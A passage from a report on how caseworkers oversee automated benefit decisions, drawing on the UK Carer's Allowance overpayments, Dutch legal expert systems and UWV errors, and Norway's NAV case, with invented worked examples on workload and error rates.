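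This could happen in a benefits office. If the software is wrong in one case in 1,000 and a caseworker handles 20 files a day, they will get a wrong result about once every ten weeks on average. A caseworker who checks every file will find nothing wrong for weeks, and may sensibly conclude that the checks aren't worth the effort. That conclusion no longer holds if a developer changes a rule. The software may have handled Anna's type of claim correctly for ten years and start getting it wrong on 1 January, and the caseworker could not have predicted this from its past results.

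The kind of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias involves diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while most research on people's reluctance to trust algorithms involves forecasts. A rules-based benefit decision is closer to diagnosis, so the Swedish, Allegheny and school-board studies, which all concern forecasts, may underestimate how readily caseworkers accept a rules-based system's output. But a caseworker who knows the law can prove that a benefit calculation is wrong, whereas nobody can prove a forecast wrong when it is made. Legal knowledge should therefore be more useful for catching errors in a benefits office than the Swedish results suggest.

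The school-board experiments also made the check unusually easy by putting the score and the contrary evidence side by side. Anna's caseworker sees a payment of 100 euros, with nothing next to it to show that it should be 200. To find the error, the caseworker has to suspect one and have time to look.

Access to more information doesn't ensure that caseworkers catch wrong output either. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials checked flagged applications by hand and could ask parents for further evidence, but the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

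### Staff who have only known the software

The Allegheny staff could assess a report without a score because they had done so for years. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The same question applies to benefits caseworkers who have never calculated a claim by hand. As they replace experienced staff, an agency can lose the skill even if no individual gets worse at it.

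Suppose that every caseworker has decided cases by hand when the system arrives, and that a tenth of the staff leave each year and are replaced by people who learn only with the software. After five years 59% of the staff have decided cases by hand, after ten years 35%, and after twenty years 12%. If the original staff catch 40% of the wrong results from a faulty rule and the replacements catch 10%, the office catches about 20% after ten years. These rates are invented, and the office would lose experience faster if the longest-serving people left first. Managers would see the number of overrides fall by half and could easily conclude that the software was improving.

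There is little evidence that this happens. Caseworkers in the AUTO-WELF countries felt that they were losing their knowledge of the field, but this was their own impression rather than a measured loss. When Assadi and Lundin left out caseworkers hired after the Swedish tool's launch, the link between longer service and less use of the tool weakened slightly, and two of their three results were no longer statistically significant. Part of the original pattern may therefore have come from newcomers who had never worked without the tool. But leaving them out also removed over 400 people from the sample, and Assadi and Lundin think the smaller sample accounts for most of the change.

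None of these studies tested caseworkers' unaided skill. An agency could test it by giving the same files, some with planted errors, to staff hired before and after automation and asking them to decide each one without the software. This would show whether the newer staff recognise fewer errors. If they recognise as many but override fewer, they lack confidence rather than knowledge.

The same test could show how much of the older staff's advantage an agency can teach. The students in the immigration experiment had never decided applications for a living, yet they rejected most of the wrong suggestions, which is encouraging for training. But the researchers had given them the relevant law, and half the suggestions were wrong, so the students would soon have had reason to be suspicious. A new caseworker has to find the relevant law and has fewer errors to learn from.

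### Experience that gives a second route to the answer

Experience is most likely to protect a claimant when it lets a caseworker reach the answer without the software. In Allegheny, caseworkers could do this because they had the call, the records and earlier practice in reading both. In Sweden, they could do it because they had learned that somebody was about to start a job. Length of service is a poor substitute because it reliably makes caseworkers more willing to disagree with the software without reliably giving them better grounds for doing so.

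Caseworkers also have to keep up with amendments to the law, or their experience of calculating by hand is no advantage. A caseworker who calculated income supplements by hand for fifteen years under an older statute that counted holiday pay as income may see that the software now correctly leaves it out and confidently "correct" Anna's 200 euros to 100. A colleague with two years' service who knows the current exclusion would be less likely to make this mistake.

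Even caseworkers with current knowledge will struggle to spot an error if the screen shows only the result. If they see monthly incomes of 1,200, 1,200 and 1,800 euros, they can ask why the third is higher, but if they see only "100 euros", they have nothing to question unless they recalculate the claim from the payslips. This fits the immigration experiment, where both groups of students did best when they could look up the rules and the data, although the experiment didn't test those displays separately from the suggestions.

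Caseworkers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. This is easier in a rules-based system, where a legal specialist can check an override within days, than in employment services, where it takes six months to see who finds work. Telling caseworkers the results gives confident ones a reason to stop changing correct outputs and hesitant ones a reason to act on what they know. If the agency also reports confirmed errors to the developers, a caseworker who spots the holiday pay in Anna's file can help the other 4,999 people too.

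## How workload limits what caseworkers check

A caseworker who knows that holiday pay doesn't count as income still needs time to open Anna's payslips and recalculate her supplement. With 60 cases in a seven-hour day, the caseworker has an average of seven minutes per case. If a proper legal check takes 20 minutes, they can check at most 21 cases (35%) a day, which leaves no time for the other 39.

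In practice every case takes some handling, such as opening the file, entering missing facts and sending the notice. If handling takes four minutes per case:

full checks per day = (420 − 4 × number of cases) ÷ 20

| Cases per day | Minutes for handling | Minutes left | Full checks | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 260 | 13 | 33% |
| 60 | 240 | 180 | 9 | 15% |
| 80 | 320 | 100 | 5 | 6% |
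| 100 | 400 | 20 | 1 | 1% |

The minutes in this example are invented, and an agency would have to time its own staff, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Caseworkers have to handle every case, so the extra work takes time away from checking. When the caseload rises by a third, from 60 to 80 a day, the share of cases that get a full check falls by more than half. A manager who counts only completed cases would see the increase in output but not the drop in checking.

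### What staff do when time runs out

If caseworkers divide the spare time equally among 60 cases, each case gets three minutes on top of its handling time. That may be enough to compare a payslip with the figures on the screen, but not to look up what the statute counts as income. Quick checks of every file can therefore catch many typing errors but almost no legal errors.

Caseworkers could also accept most outputs unread. Accepting is usually the fastest option, while overriding can be very slow. If a check takes 20 minutes and the agency requires a written justification that takes another 15, each override takes 35 minutes, long enough to handle five ordinary cases. A caseworker with a daily quota falls behind with every override, even a correct one.

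A third response is to check only the cases that the software flags, for example because a wage is missing. This works well for errors that the flags are designed to find, but badly for rule errors. If the software wrongly counts holiday pay as income, it will not flag claims for that error. Some affected claims will be flagged for other reasons, such as a missing wage, but a caseworker who only supplies the wage will miss the rule error.

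Full checks on a few randomly chosen files are much better at revealing a rule error than at catching errors in individual cases. Suppose a faulty rule affects 5% of cases and a caseworker fully checks nine random files a day. After five days, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 45 files contains the error. If the caseworker knows the exclusion and reports the error, one file is enough to start a repair. The same nine checks a day would catch at most 15% of case errors, because each must be found separately.

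Finally, staff can let alerts wait in a queue. This is harmless if the queue grows in busy months and shrinks in quiet ones. But if 100 alerts arrive every week and staff have time for 50, the backlog grows by 2,600 a year. If the system also puts the most promising alerts first, some of the others will never be checked.

Time pressure can make caseworkers accept more wrong outputs for two reasons. They may not open the payslips, or they may open them, see something odd and trust the software anyway. Both cases look the same in the agency's records. More time would help with the first problem but might do little for the second. An experiment with planted errors could tell these problems apart by recording which documents caseworkers open.

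Pressure can increase or reduce reliance on software, because it pushes people towards whatever is quickest. In most benefit systems, the quickest option is to accept the proposed amount. But if a caseworker first has to answer 20 questions to get a recommendation, it may be quicker to decide without the tool. An experiment with such a tool could find that pressure reduces reliance, but that result wouldn't apply to an office where the amount is already on the screen.

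### Where the minutes come from

Individual caseworkers seldom decide how many cases they get or how long an override takes. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on front-line oversight concentrated on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on automated systems and neglected working conditions. Her framework draws on research on street-level bureaucracy, which studies how front-line officials apply policy, and on human–computer interaction, which studies how people use software.

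She used the framework in a mixed-methods study of a profiling algorithm in Polish public employment offices and identified four types of factors that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In an office like Anna's, policy would include whether the rules permit an override, and organisation would include the seven minutes. Professionalism could cover whether caseworkers have the training to check a legal calculation and see it as their job. Technology would include whether the screen shows the monthly incomes or only the final amount.

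Warning staff about automation bias is not enough to fix oversight, because caseworkers also need time to find out whether a result is wrong and authority to change it. If either is missing, providing the other won't help. For example, twenty extra minutes won't help a caseworker who has no authority to change the result.

The history of the Polish tool suggests how policy can work against oversight. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, all Polish employment offices had to use it between 2014 and 2019. Before then, front-line staff assessed jobseekers using broad legal categories, such as long-term unemployment or single parenthood. Critics objected that this was opaque, gave staff too much discretion and gave higher-skilled jobseekers better access to programmes. If staff had often overruled the tool, they would have restored some of the discretion critics wanted to remove.

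Whether automating routine handling eases the time pressure on caseworkers depends on how managers use the time it saves. Two Swedish municipalities, each with fewer than 50,000 residents, automated parts of their social assistance mainly to save time. In one, the software proposes decisions on applications, while in the other it mostly transfers applications into the caseworkers' own system. In interviews in 2021, 17 managers and staff described using the time to handle more applications or to see more of their clients. They didn't think automation improved the quality of the service.

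Both are reasonable uses of time, but neither involves checking decisions. In the earlier example, suppose software cuts handling time from four minutes per case to three. If the caseload stays at 60, the caseworker can make 12 full checks a day instead of nine, which raises the share of cases fully checked from 15% to 20%. If managers raise the caseload to 80, the office handles more cases, but the caseworker is back to nine checks a day and the share falls to 11%.

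Software can also add to caseworkers' workload. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing a US child welfare agency. Such agencies are outside social law but face similar pressures. When algorithms disrupted the agency's procedures, caseworkers had to do "repair work" with the same limited time and resources. One simple tool led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

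### Carer's Allowance: half the alerts unchecked

The UK's Carer's Allowance is for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In the 2025–26 financial year it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax, national insurance and certain expenses. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment. In late 2024 about 144,500 recipients in England and Wales also had a paid job.

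The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) reports that between 2019 and 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five working claimants. The true figure could be considerably higher, because for most of that period DWP looked at only about half of the alerts about possible overpayments.

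Employers send payroll data to HMRC each time they pay someone, and since autumn 2018 the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service (VEPS) has used this data to alert DWP when a carer appears to earn too much. The software discards some alerts, such as those with no live claim. A caseworker has to look at the rest, because the carer may already have reported the change or may have expenses that bring the earnings back under the limit. In 2022–23 staff investigated 50,000 cases and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 of them, about a quarter.

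Staff processed around 50% of alerts each year from 2020–21 to 2023–24 because of a staffing decision. DWP had justified VEPS as a "Spend to Save" project, with a target for savings from recovering and preventing overpayments. Government auditors found that DWP could meet its targets by investigating about half the alerts, and it had staff for about half. Sayce thinks that colleagues outside the fraud and error team might have argued for more staff if they had considered the business case from the carers' point of view.

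Between 2016 and 2018, an earlier DWP system found an average of 3,220 cases a month that were worth investigating, and managers asked the team to investigate 380 of them (12%). In 2019, DWP nevertheless told a parliamentary committee that it had enough staff to make the best use of VEPS.

### How the queue turned small excesses into large debts

Leaving an alert unread is much more costly with this benefit than with most others, because the debt grows by a full week's payment however small the excess. At £83.30 a week, a carer who is always a penny over the limit owes £333 if a caseworker acts after four weeks. After three years the debt is almost £13,000, although the carer has earned only £1.56 too much. In 2023–24 DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, of which 339 were over £10,000. (These include overpayments with other causes.)

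An algorithm ranked alerts for staff using only the type of alert and how often the employer paid the carer. It did not use how far the carer's earnings were over the limit or whether they fluctuated, so a carer who had been over the limit for three years could have the same priority as one who had just crossed it.

Alerts expired after 187 days unless another arrived for the same person, which restarted the 187 days. A carer who exceeded the earnings limit once might therefore drop out of the queue unchecked, while one who exceeded it every month would stay in the queue but might never reach the front. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the system for more than five years. When caseworkers opened an alert, they reviewed the carer's earnings as far back as 2019, so their first contact with the carer could be a demand to repay several years' payments.

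The average overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that DWP was finding overpayments earlier. But the algorithm doesn't seem to have picked the most useful alerts. In 2024–25 staff worked further down the queue, processing 76% of alerts, and about the same proportion of investigations as before found an overpayment. That proportion should have fallen if the best alerts had come first. However, in October 2024 DWP also began prompting staff to switch on alerts for each new claim, which may have changed the mix of alerts and affected this comparison.

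If the unprocessed alerts were about as likely to reveal overpayments as the processed ones, DWP may have missed roughly another 12,600 overpayments in 2022–23. Staff will have caught some of these later, when the same carer triggered a new alert, but by then the debt would usually have grown.

Working methods also took up caseworkers' time. The main computer system dates from 1997 and doesn't connect to DWP's other systems, so caseworkers copied information between programs by hand. They had to finish each alert the algorithm assigned before they could get another, which stopped them from dealing with similar cases together. In 2022 DWP freed some time by moving telephone calls to a contractor, G4S. But G4S staff couldn't make benefit decisions, so they sent complicated questions back to caseworkers on a form, and if the form was incomplete, the caseworker still had to ring the carer.

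In summer 2024 DWP tried texting carers when it received an alert. It sent over 3,500 texts, got nearly 2,000 replies and identified about 2,500 overpayments. DWP considered the trial inefficient because it took so much staff time, although it went on testing other ways to use texts. A text can warn a carer within days, before a large debt builds up, but staff have to deal with the replies.

### More time would not have fixed the guidance

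Some of the debts were wrong in law, and a shortage of staff didn't cause those errors. The regulations let decision makers average a carer's earnings over five weeks or another suitable period. For example, a carer might earn £150 in each of three weeks and £250 in the fourth, with a weekly limit of £196. If decision makers assess each week separately, the carer is over the limit once and owes £83.30. But the four-week average is £175, so the carer would owe nothing if they used that instead.

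The regulations don't specify when to average, and tribunals have reached different conclusions. In 2020 DWP issued internal guidance that allowed averaging only under very narrow conditions. Several staff told Sayce that they had never had a case that met them. The team that processed the alerts didn't routinely average at all. DWP appears to have developed the guidance without testing it or consulting its policy and legal teams, and later identified concerns that it was inconsistent with the legislation. (Robodebt made the opposite mistake by averaging earnings where the law didn't support it.)

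Even with an hour for every alert, a caseworker who followed this guidance would have reached the wrong answer. If DWP had processed every alert from 2020 onwards, it would have caught genuine overpayments sooner but also issued more debts that carers didn't owe. Staff needed to compare the internal guidance with the regulations or with DWP's published guide for decision makers to see the problem, and then needed someone senior to act on what they found. This is close to a rule error, except that the faulty rule was in staff instructions rather than code.

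DWP also took a shortcut with penalties. It can add a £50 civil penalty when a claimant fails to report a change without a reasonable excuse. Around 2017, it changed the default for Carer's Allowance so that staff would apply the penalty unless they found mitigating circumstances. By 2023–24, they were applying it in half of overpayment cases, 30,129 times in a year. Sayce heard that staff were careful to look for mitigating circumstances, but many carers didn't know what to tell them because they didn't understand which rule they had broken.

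Staff also had to calculate what overpaid carers might be owed in other benefits, and this was often done late. Most recipients of Carer's Allowance also get Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a claimant of both who was overpaid Carer's Allowance was probably underpaid Universal Credit. No automatic process connected the two benefits. Six-month delays in paying the arrears were common, and some carers repaid debts that the arrears should have partly or fully cancelled.

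### The government's response

The government funded DWP to check all incoming alerts from 2025–26 and work through the old ones. DWP published Sayce's review in November 2025 and accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations at least in part. It had already updated the averaging guidance. The minister apologised to carers in the House of Commons and cited the unchecked alerts as an example of what had gone wrong, according to Westminster Brief's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*. In the government's announcement, *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*, Sayce welcomed DWP's work on the backlog.

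DWP began reassessing old cases on 13 April 2026. The ministerial statement *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (UK Parliament, 2026) dates the faulty guidance from April 2015 to September 2025, five years further back than Sayce does. DWP expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, so staff will open about eight files for each one they correct. The budget for repairing the effects of a decade of faulty guidance is £75 million over three years, or up to £375 per file.

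Reassessments were still pending in October 2026. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), the minister said DWP already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases, so most carers didn't have to do anything. Carers with older cases, for which DWP may have deleted the records, will have to apply through an online form.

Large debts have continued to appear. The Guardian's *Many carers hit with demands to repay more than £20,000 despite reforms* (2026) reports 32,559 earnings-related overpayments in 2025–26, worth £33 million. That is about £1,000 each, close to the average for all Carer's Allowance overpayments two years earlier. Checking every alert may still be working, because staff who clear a backlog will find debts that started years ago, which can keep the total high even if new overpayments are stopped quickly. Figures on when each overpayment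 began would show whether DWP now catches them sooner.

The government has also considered removing the cliff edge. In *Views sought to transform benefit paid to carers* (2026), DWP asked for evidence on reducing the benefit more gradually. UA.News' *UK plans to abolish benefit-loss rule for carers* cites an October 2026 Guardian report that ministers planned to take away £1 of benefit for each £1 earned over the limit, but that the digital system wouldn't be ready before the end of the decade. Under that rule, the carer who earned a penny too much every week for three years would owe £1.56, so an unread alert would matter far less.

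### Does a heavier caseload cause more errors?

The Carer's Allowance figures link staffing to the number of overpayments DWP finds, not the number that exist. When a department hires more people to check, its recorded errors can rise even as its decisions improve. An office with no time to check may record hardly any errors. A fair comparison needs outside specialists to re-decide a random sample of cases from each office.

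Even with good measurements, a correlation between caseload and errors wouldn't show that one caused the other. An office in a poor district may have both more claims per caseworker and more complicated claims. Errors also create work, so an office could be overloaded partly because it makes so many mistakes. In the office with 60 cases a day, an error rate of 2% means 1.2 wrong decisions a day. If each later takes 45 minutes of calls, reviews and corrections, the caseworker loses 54 minutes and can make only six full checks instead of nine. At an error rate of 4%, the caseworker can make only three.

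Before-and-after comparisons can be just as unclear. Indiana, for example, made other changes when it funded its food assistance reviewers. An agency about to hire more caseworkers can get a clearer answer by choosing at random which teams receive them first. If the teams draw from the same pool of claims and specialists re-decide a sample from each team, a difference in errors while only some teams have the extra caseworkers is good evidence of how a lighter caseload affects errors.

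## Legal misjudgements by the staff who enter the facts

A lighter caseload gives caseworkers time to read a file, but they still have to decide what its facts mean in law. Rules-based software often leaves this step to them. The screen shows a question such as "Do they share a household?" or "Is this payment income?", and the caseworker ticks yes or no. The answer is a legal conclusion, even though the question looks factual. If the caseworker gets it wrong, the software will calculate the wrong benefit even when its code follows the statute correctly.

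### One sofa, two entitlements

Anna's brother, who has slept on her sofa since March, is one such case. In this example, the invented statute also covers shared households. Two people share a household if both have their main home at the same address and both contribute to its costs. Each then receives half the amount by which their combined monthly income falls below 2,400 euros.

Anna earns 1,200 euros a month and her brother earns 900. He moved in with Anna when he separated from his wife. He buys groceries most weeks but pays no rent. His post still goes to the flat he owns with his wife, and he says he will be gone by autumn.

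One caseworker reasons that a main home is where a person has settled. The brother has his own flat and plans to leave, so the caseworker considers him a guest and discounts the groceries because guests often bring them. The caseworker enters "no", and Anna receives (1,600 − 1,200) ÷ 2 = 200 euros.

A colleague reasons that a main home is where a person actually lives, and the brother has slept nowhere else for three months. The colleague also counts weekly groceries as a contribution to costs, so enters "yes", and Anna receives (2,400 − 2,100) ÷ 2 = 150 euros.

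The two caseworkers agree on every fact, and neither has been careless. Until a court or the legislators settle what "main home" means, nobody can prove either of them wrong, yet Anna's supplement depends on which caseworker handles her file. If a court later adopts the colleague's reading, every earlier "no" on similar facts will have led to an overpayment.

Other classifications have one right answer, but the caseworker has to know how to find it. If Anna's payslip lists her 600 euros of holiday pay as a "summer payment", a caseworker may enter it as ordinary wages without checking her employment contract, which would show that it is holiday pay. Her supplement then falls to 100 euros, the same amount that the faulty code produced, although this time the code correctly excludes holiday pay.

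The risk of error grows with the number of legal questions a caseworker has to answer. A caseworker who answers each one correctly 98% of the time will get at least one wrong in about 18% of claims with ten such questions, if the mistakes are independent. The mistakes are also hard to find afterwards. If the system stores only the "no", a reviewer sees a single claimant and correct arithmetic. The details about the sofa and the groceries are in a letter or an interview note, if anyone wrote them down.

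### What Dutch researchers found in the files

Around 2000, Dutch researchers studied this problem in what they called expert systems, programs that present questions to an official and apply coded legal rules to the answers. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) drew on the literature to identify five causes of wrong decisions that lie in the interaction between the program and its user, rather than in flaws in the program's rules or reasoning. They then used the list to look for risks in a municipality that processed income support claims with such a system. An agency can use such a list to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate how many it will find.

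The best source of numbers is the legal scholar Marga Groothuis's research on case files. Groothuis and Svensson (2000), in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, asked whether expert systems improve decisions. Groothuis (2006), in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, describes the method and results of two case studies. Groothuis drew random samples of decisions, obtained each file and checked it against a list of requirements from the benefit statute and general administrative law.

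The first system handled housing benefit for the Dutch planning ministry. It processed 75% of applications without an official and needed data from officials for the rest. Between July 1997 and July 1998 the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications. Groothuis examined 200 of them and found 21 errors, none of which concerned the content of the decision. Sixteen decisions gave inadequate reasons because some standard paragraphs left out steps. In three cases the system didn't verify data when the law required it to, and in two an official made a typing mistake that didn't change the amount.

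Finding no content errors in 200 decisions is a good result, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 15,000 decisions that year. The result is also partly due to the law. Groothuis explains that the rules for housing benefit are complicated but leave no room for judgement, so officials presumably had little to classify.

Social assistance leaves more to the official. The second system, MR-ABW, helped officials in about 20% of Dutch municipalities to decide these claims. It asked them questions, showed intermediate conclusions and drafted a report and a decision. Groothuis examined 30 of the 1,145 decisions on first applications that one municipality made in 1999, and found 25 errors:

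| Software support for the task | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The only error made with full support from the system involved a parent's wages. The law allowed the municipality to disregard part of the wages of parents with a child under five, which raised their benefit. The claimant qualified but didn't get the disregard, although the system could work out eligibility from the official's answers. Groothuis thinks the official probably answered one of the questions wrongly.

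The five content errors with incomplete support arose from an omission rather than a misread question. Before cutting a claimant's benefit as a sanction, officials had to weigh certain circumstances, but they left this step out. The system drafted the text of the sanction but gave no help with the weighing, and the officials seem to have treated the questions on the screen as a complete list of what the law required. Similarly, in the eleven wording errors, officials could have corrected an inadequate draft by hand but didn't.

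The manager of the municipality's social security department agreed that there had been errors, which makes the findings more credible. But the sample is tiny. If the eight content errors were in eight different files, 27% of the decisions were affected, and the municipality's true share could be anywhere from 12% to 46%.

The table also doesn't show which tasks are riskiest, because Groothuis doesn't report how many tasks of each type the officials performed. If they performed 300 fully supported tasks and 60 unsupported ones, for example, one error in the first group would be a rate of 0.3%, and eight in the second would be 13%. If the system fully supported only a few tasks, the difference between the rates would largely disappear.

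### With and without the software

Neither case study included decisions made without software, so Groothuis couldn't show how many errors the systems prevented. Evaluations of Tessec, a social assistance system from the 1980s, address that question more directly. Svensson (2002) reports that several studies showed Tessec could improve decisions under the Dutch General Assistance Act. However, Groothuis notes that the early experiments with legal expert systems took place in laboratories. If researchers give participants the facts in writing, a good result shows that the software helps people apply rules, but it is much weaker evidence that officials would gather and classify those facts correctly when dealing with a claimant in person.

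Municipalities declined to adopt Tessec despite its good evaluations, and its development stopped. Yet by the early 2000s they were widely using the MR systems, which Svensson describes as very similar. He attributes the change to a new attitude towards the role of legislation. In a separate chapter, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, he adds the professional status of the officials and the closer scrutiny of their work. Wide use is therefore not evidence that the software reduces errors.

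Systems of this type are still common. About 80 municipalities use one family of them, according to *Social Domain*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Another entry, *Social domain PKO knowledge systems*, says the software turns complex decisions into simple questions and answers. It also claims that the software "generates a legally correct and complete decision", which can be true only if the official's answers are right.

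The municipality of Rijswijk, which has used such a system since 2004, is more careful. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Process Knowledge Support*, lists misinterpreted rules and incomplete input as risks, and training, technical checks in the software and spot checks as remedies. A technical check can reject a birth date in the future, but not a wrong "no" about the brother on the sofa, because "yes" and "no" are both valid entries.

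### Wrong daily wages at UWV

In the summer of 2024 it became known that the Dutch agency UWV had been setting many disability benefits wrongly under the WIA, the law for people whose long-term illness limits their ability to work. The best-documented errors concern the "daily wage", the past-earnings figure UWV uses to set the benefit.

To calculate a benefit based on average earnings, staff have to decide which earnings and periods count. In an invented example, a woman earned 2,400 euros a month for nine months of the year before she fell ill, and nothing in the other three months. Her average is 1,800 euros a month over twelve months or 2,400 over nine. If the benefit is 70% of the average, the difference is 420 euros a month. The payroll record shows that she had no earnings for three months, but the caseworker may also have to establish the reason and how the law treats it.

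The error rate for the daily wage was about 5.0% before 2020, 12.5% from 2020 to 2024 and 3.0% in 2025. These figures come from the Ministerie van SZW's *Voortgangsbrief mismatch sociaal-medisch beoordelen, hersteloperatie en kwaliteitsverbeteringen UWV* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch minister of social affairs. The figures don't separate legal misjudgements from slips in typing or arithmetic.

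*Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen*, a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), lists four causes of the increase. During the pandemic UWV cut back its quality checks and staff worked from home. New staff received less training and induction, and the method of calculating the daily wage changed. These causes could easily have reinforced each other, because new caseworkers working from home couldn't as easily ask a colleague about an empty month, and even experienced colleagues were new to the changed method.

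The rise from 5.0% to 12.5% is a 2.5-fold increase in real benefits work, where such figures are rare. It would be wrong to use 2.5 as the multiplier for inexperience, because it combines the effects of all four causes.

Poor quality control also let the errors go on for years. The Ministerie van SZW admitted in December 2025 that for a long time neither it nor UWV had a clear view of the increase in errors. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, quality reports had mostly covered how the checking processes worked rather than outcomes such as wrong benefits. With this kind of reporting, an office can show that every file had its second signature even if one daily wage in eight is wrong. In its *Jaarverslag 2025*, UWV accepts that its quality management needs to improve and describes a new programme with quality requirements for the whole organisation.

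The improvement in 2025 was uneven. The Ministerie van SZW reports that the share of all WIA decisions that were wrong fell from 11.5% in the first quarter to 7.5% in the third, then rose to 8.3% in the fourth. The error rate for daily wages was only 3.0%, so most of the remaining errors are probably in other parts of the decision. For the Wajong, the error rate rose to 7.7%, from an average of 4.3% in the previous period, and UWV was still analysing why.

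Correcting the old decisions is slow. In a committee debate published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), a member of parliament put the number of files under review at 43,000 and welcomed the decision not to reclaim overpayments. By June 2026, UWV was examining the first files and telling people if their benefit would stay the same. Payments to people who had received too little were due to start in October 2026, and the government aimed to finish in 2027. It planned to pay a single sum that doesn't count as income, to minimise the harm to people's other means-tested benefits.

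The minister decided not to extend the review of daily wages beyond the years 2020 to 2024 because the error rate in 2025 was lower than in 2019. This is a sensible way to ration specialists' time when more than 11,000 people have waited over six months for a first assessment. But a 3.0% error rate still means 30 wrong daily wages in every 1,000, and the people affected have to notice the error themselves.

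### When every reviewer has learned the same wrong rule

UWV could have found many of its errors by checking more files, because somebody there knew the right method. In Norway, extra checks did not reveal the caseworkers' mistake for years because the checkers were making it too.

The Norwegian National Insurance Act made certain benefits, including sick pay and the work assessment allowance, conditional on staying in Norway. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, where social security rules let people keep such benefits while staying in another member country. NAV, the welfare administration, applied the Norwegian condition as if those rules didn't restrict it. When recipients had been in Spain or Sweden without permission, NAV demanded the money back and reported some of them to the police. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, and courts convicted dozens, some of whom went to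 prison.

The government acknowledged the error in October 2019. A commission of inquiry found in its 2020 report, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Zone"), that officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had all overlooked the European rules. Each case had passed through several institutions that could each have stopped it.

The facts were usually not in dispute. A caseworker could correctly establish that someone had spent three weeks in Spain and still be wrong about whether this was a breach. A second caseworker with the same instructions would have made the same mistake, and so would a judge who read only the Norwegian act. High agreement between reviewers would therefore have looked like proof of quality even when the decisions were wrong.

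The National Insurance Court, which hears appeals against NAV's decisions, began to rule against the practice in 2017, taking the European regulation as its starting point. But NAV was slow to change the practice, so the court's correct reading of the law didn't immediately protect anyone other than the people who had appealed.

### Training, guidance and the wording of questions

Training is the usual remedy for legal misjudgements, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. Groothuis recommended additional training to make officials aware of the risk of relying too much on the software, but didn't test it. The Dutch auditors' finding about new staff at UWV suggests that cutting training does harm, but doesn't show how much. UWV's daily-wage errors fell sharply in 2025, but the agency was under intense scrutiny and changing several things at once.

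Guidance texts clearly change what caseworkers do. Their effect on accuracy depends on whether the text is right, as the Carer's Allowance instructions on averaging showed. The results of the Dutch immigration experiment mildly support giving guidance at the point of decision, but the researchers didn't test the guidance separately from the software's suggestions.

The clearest improvement at UWV came from automating a step that staff used to do. Until August 2025, staff made mistakes in an average of 4.4% of cases when they processed a pay period without wages. UWV automated this step on 4 August, and the Ministerie van SZW says in a letter that these errors can now occur only very rarely. The minister also extended the repair operation to cases that staff had calculated before that date. A single measure with a known date is better evidence than a general improvement over a year, but the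 letter gives no error rate for the months after the change.

This works where the law has a fixed answer and the data to find it are available. For Anna's household, a developer could replace the legal question with factual ones, such as how many of the last 90 nights the brother slept there, whether he has another home he can use, and what he pays for. Caseworkers would probably answer these more consistently, but somebody still has to draw a legal conclusion from the answers. *Three Generations of Computerized Systems for Public Administration* describes how computerising legal decisions replaces vague criteria with strict ones. If the developer codes "more than 60 nights means a shared household", a rule error may replace the caseworkers' scattered misjudgements.

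An agency can avoid this by storing the factual answers and leaving the conclusion to the caseworker, with the legal test and a few decided cases on the same screen. Caseworkers may still disagree about whether someone sleeping on a sofa has their main home there, but a reviewer could see the recorded facts, such as the 90 nights and the groceries. If a court later settled the meaning of "main home", the agency could search those facts for the decisions it had to reopen.

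Consistency alone is a poor measure of whether new wording works. *An Intelligent System for Case Review and Risk Assessment in Social Services* describes DISXPERT, a rules-based tool for referring disability benefit recipients to vocational rehabilitation, which was meant to help caseworkers without full professional training reach "unbiased and consistent" decisions. NAV's decisions on stays abroad were consistent but legally wrong.

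To test the new question fairly, the agency could give the same files to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers, one with the old question and one with the new, and compare their answers with those of specialists who had worked from the statute, the case law and any European rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 answers from each group. For a fall from 5% to 3%, it would need about 1,500. Difficult files such as Anna's would therefore be more useful than a random sample in which most claimants live alone. The agency could test a training course in the same way, and repeat the test some months later to find out how much the caseworkers had forgotten.

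## What the law requires of human reviewers

Two regulations contain most of the European Union's rules about people who review automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all software that processes personal data, but its special rule on automated decisions depends on whether a person really takes part. The AI Act of 2024 has more detailed requirements for reviewers, but they apply only if the software counts as AI, and much benefit software probably doesn't. Neither law sets a minimum review time per case or requires reviewers to pass a test on benefit law.

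### When a caseworker's role is only formal

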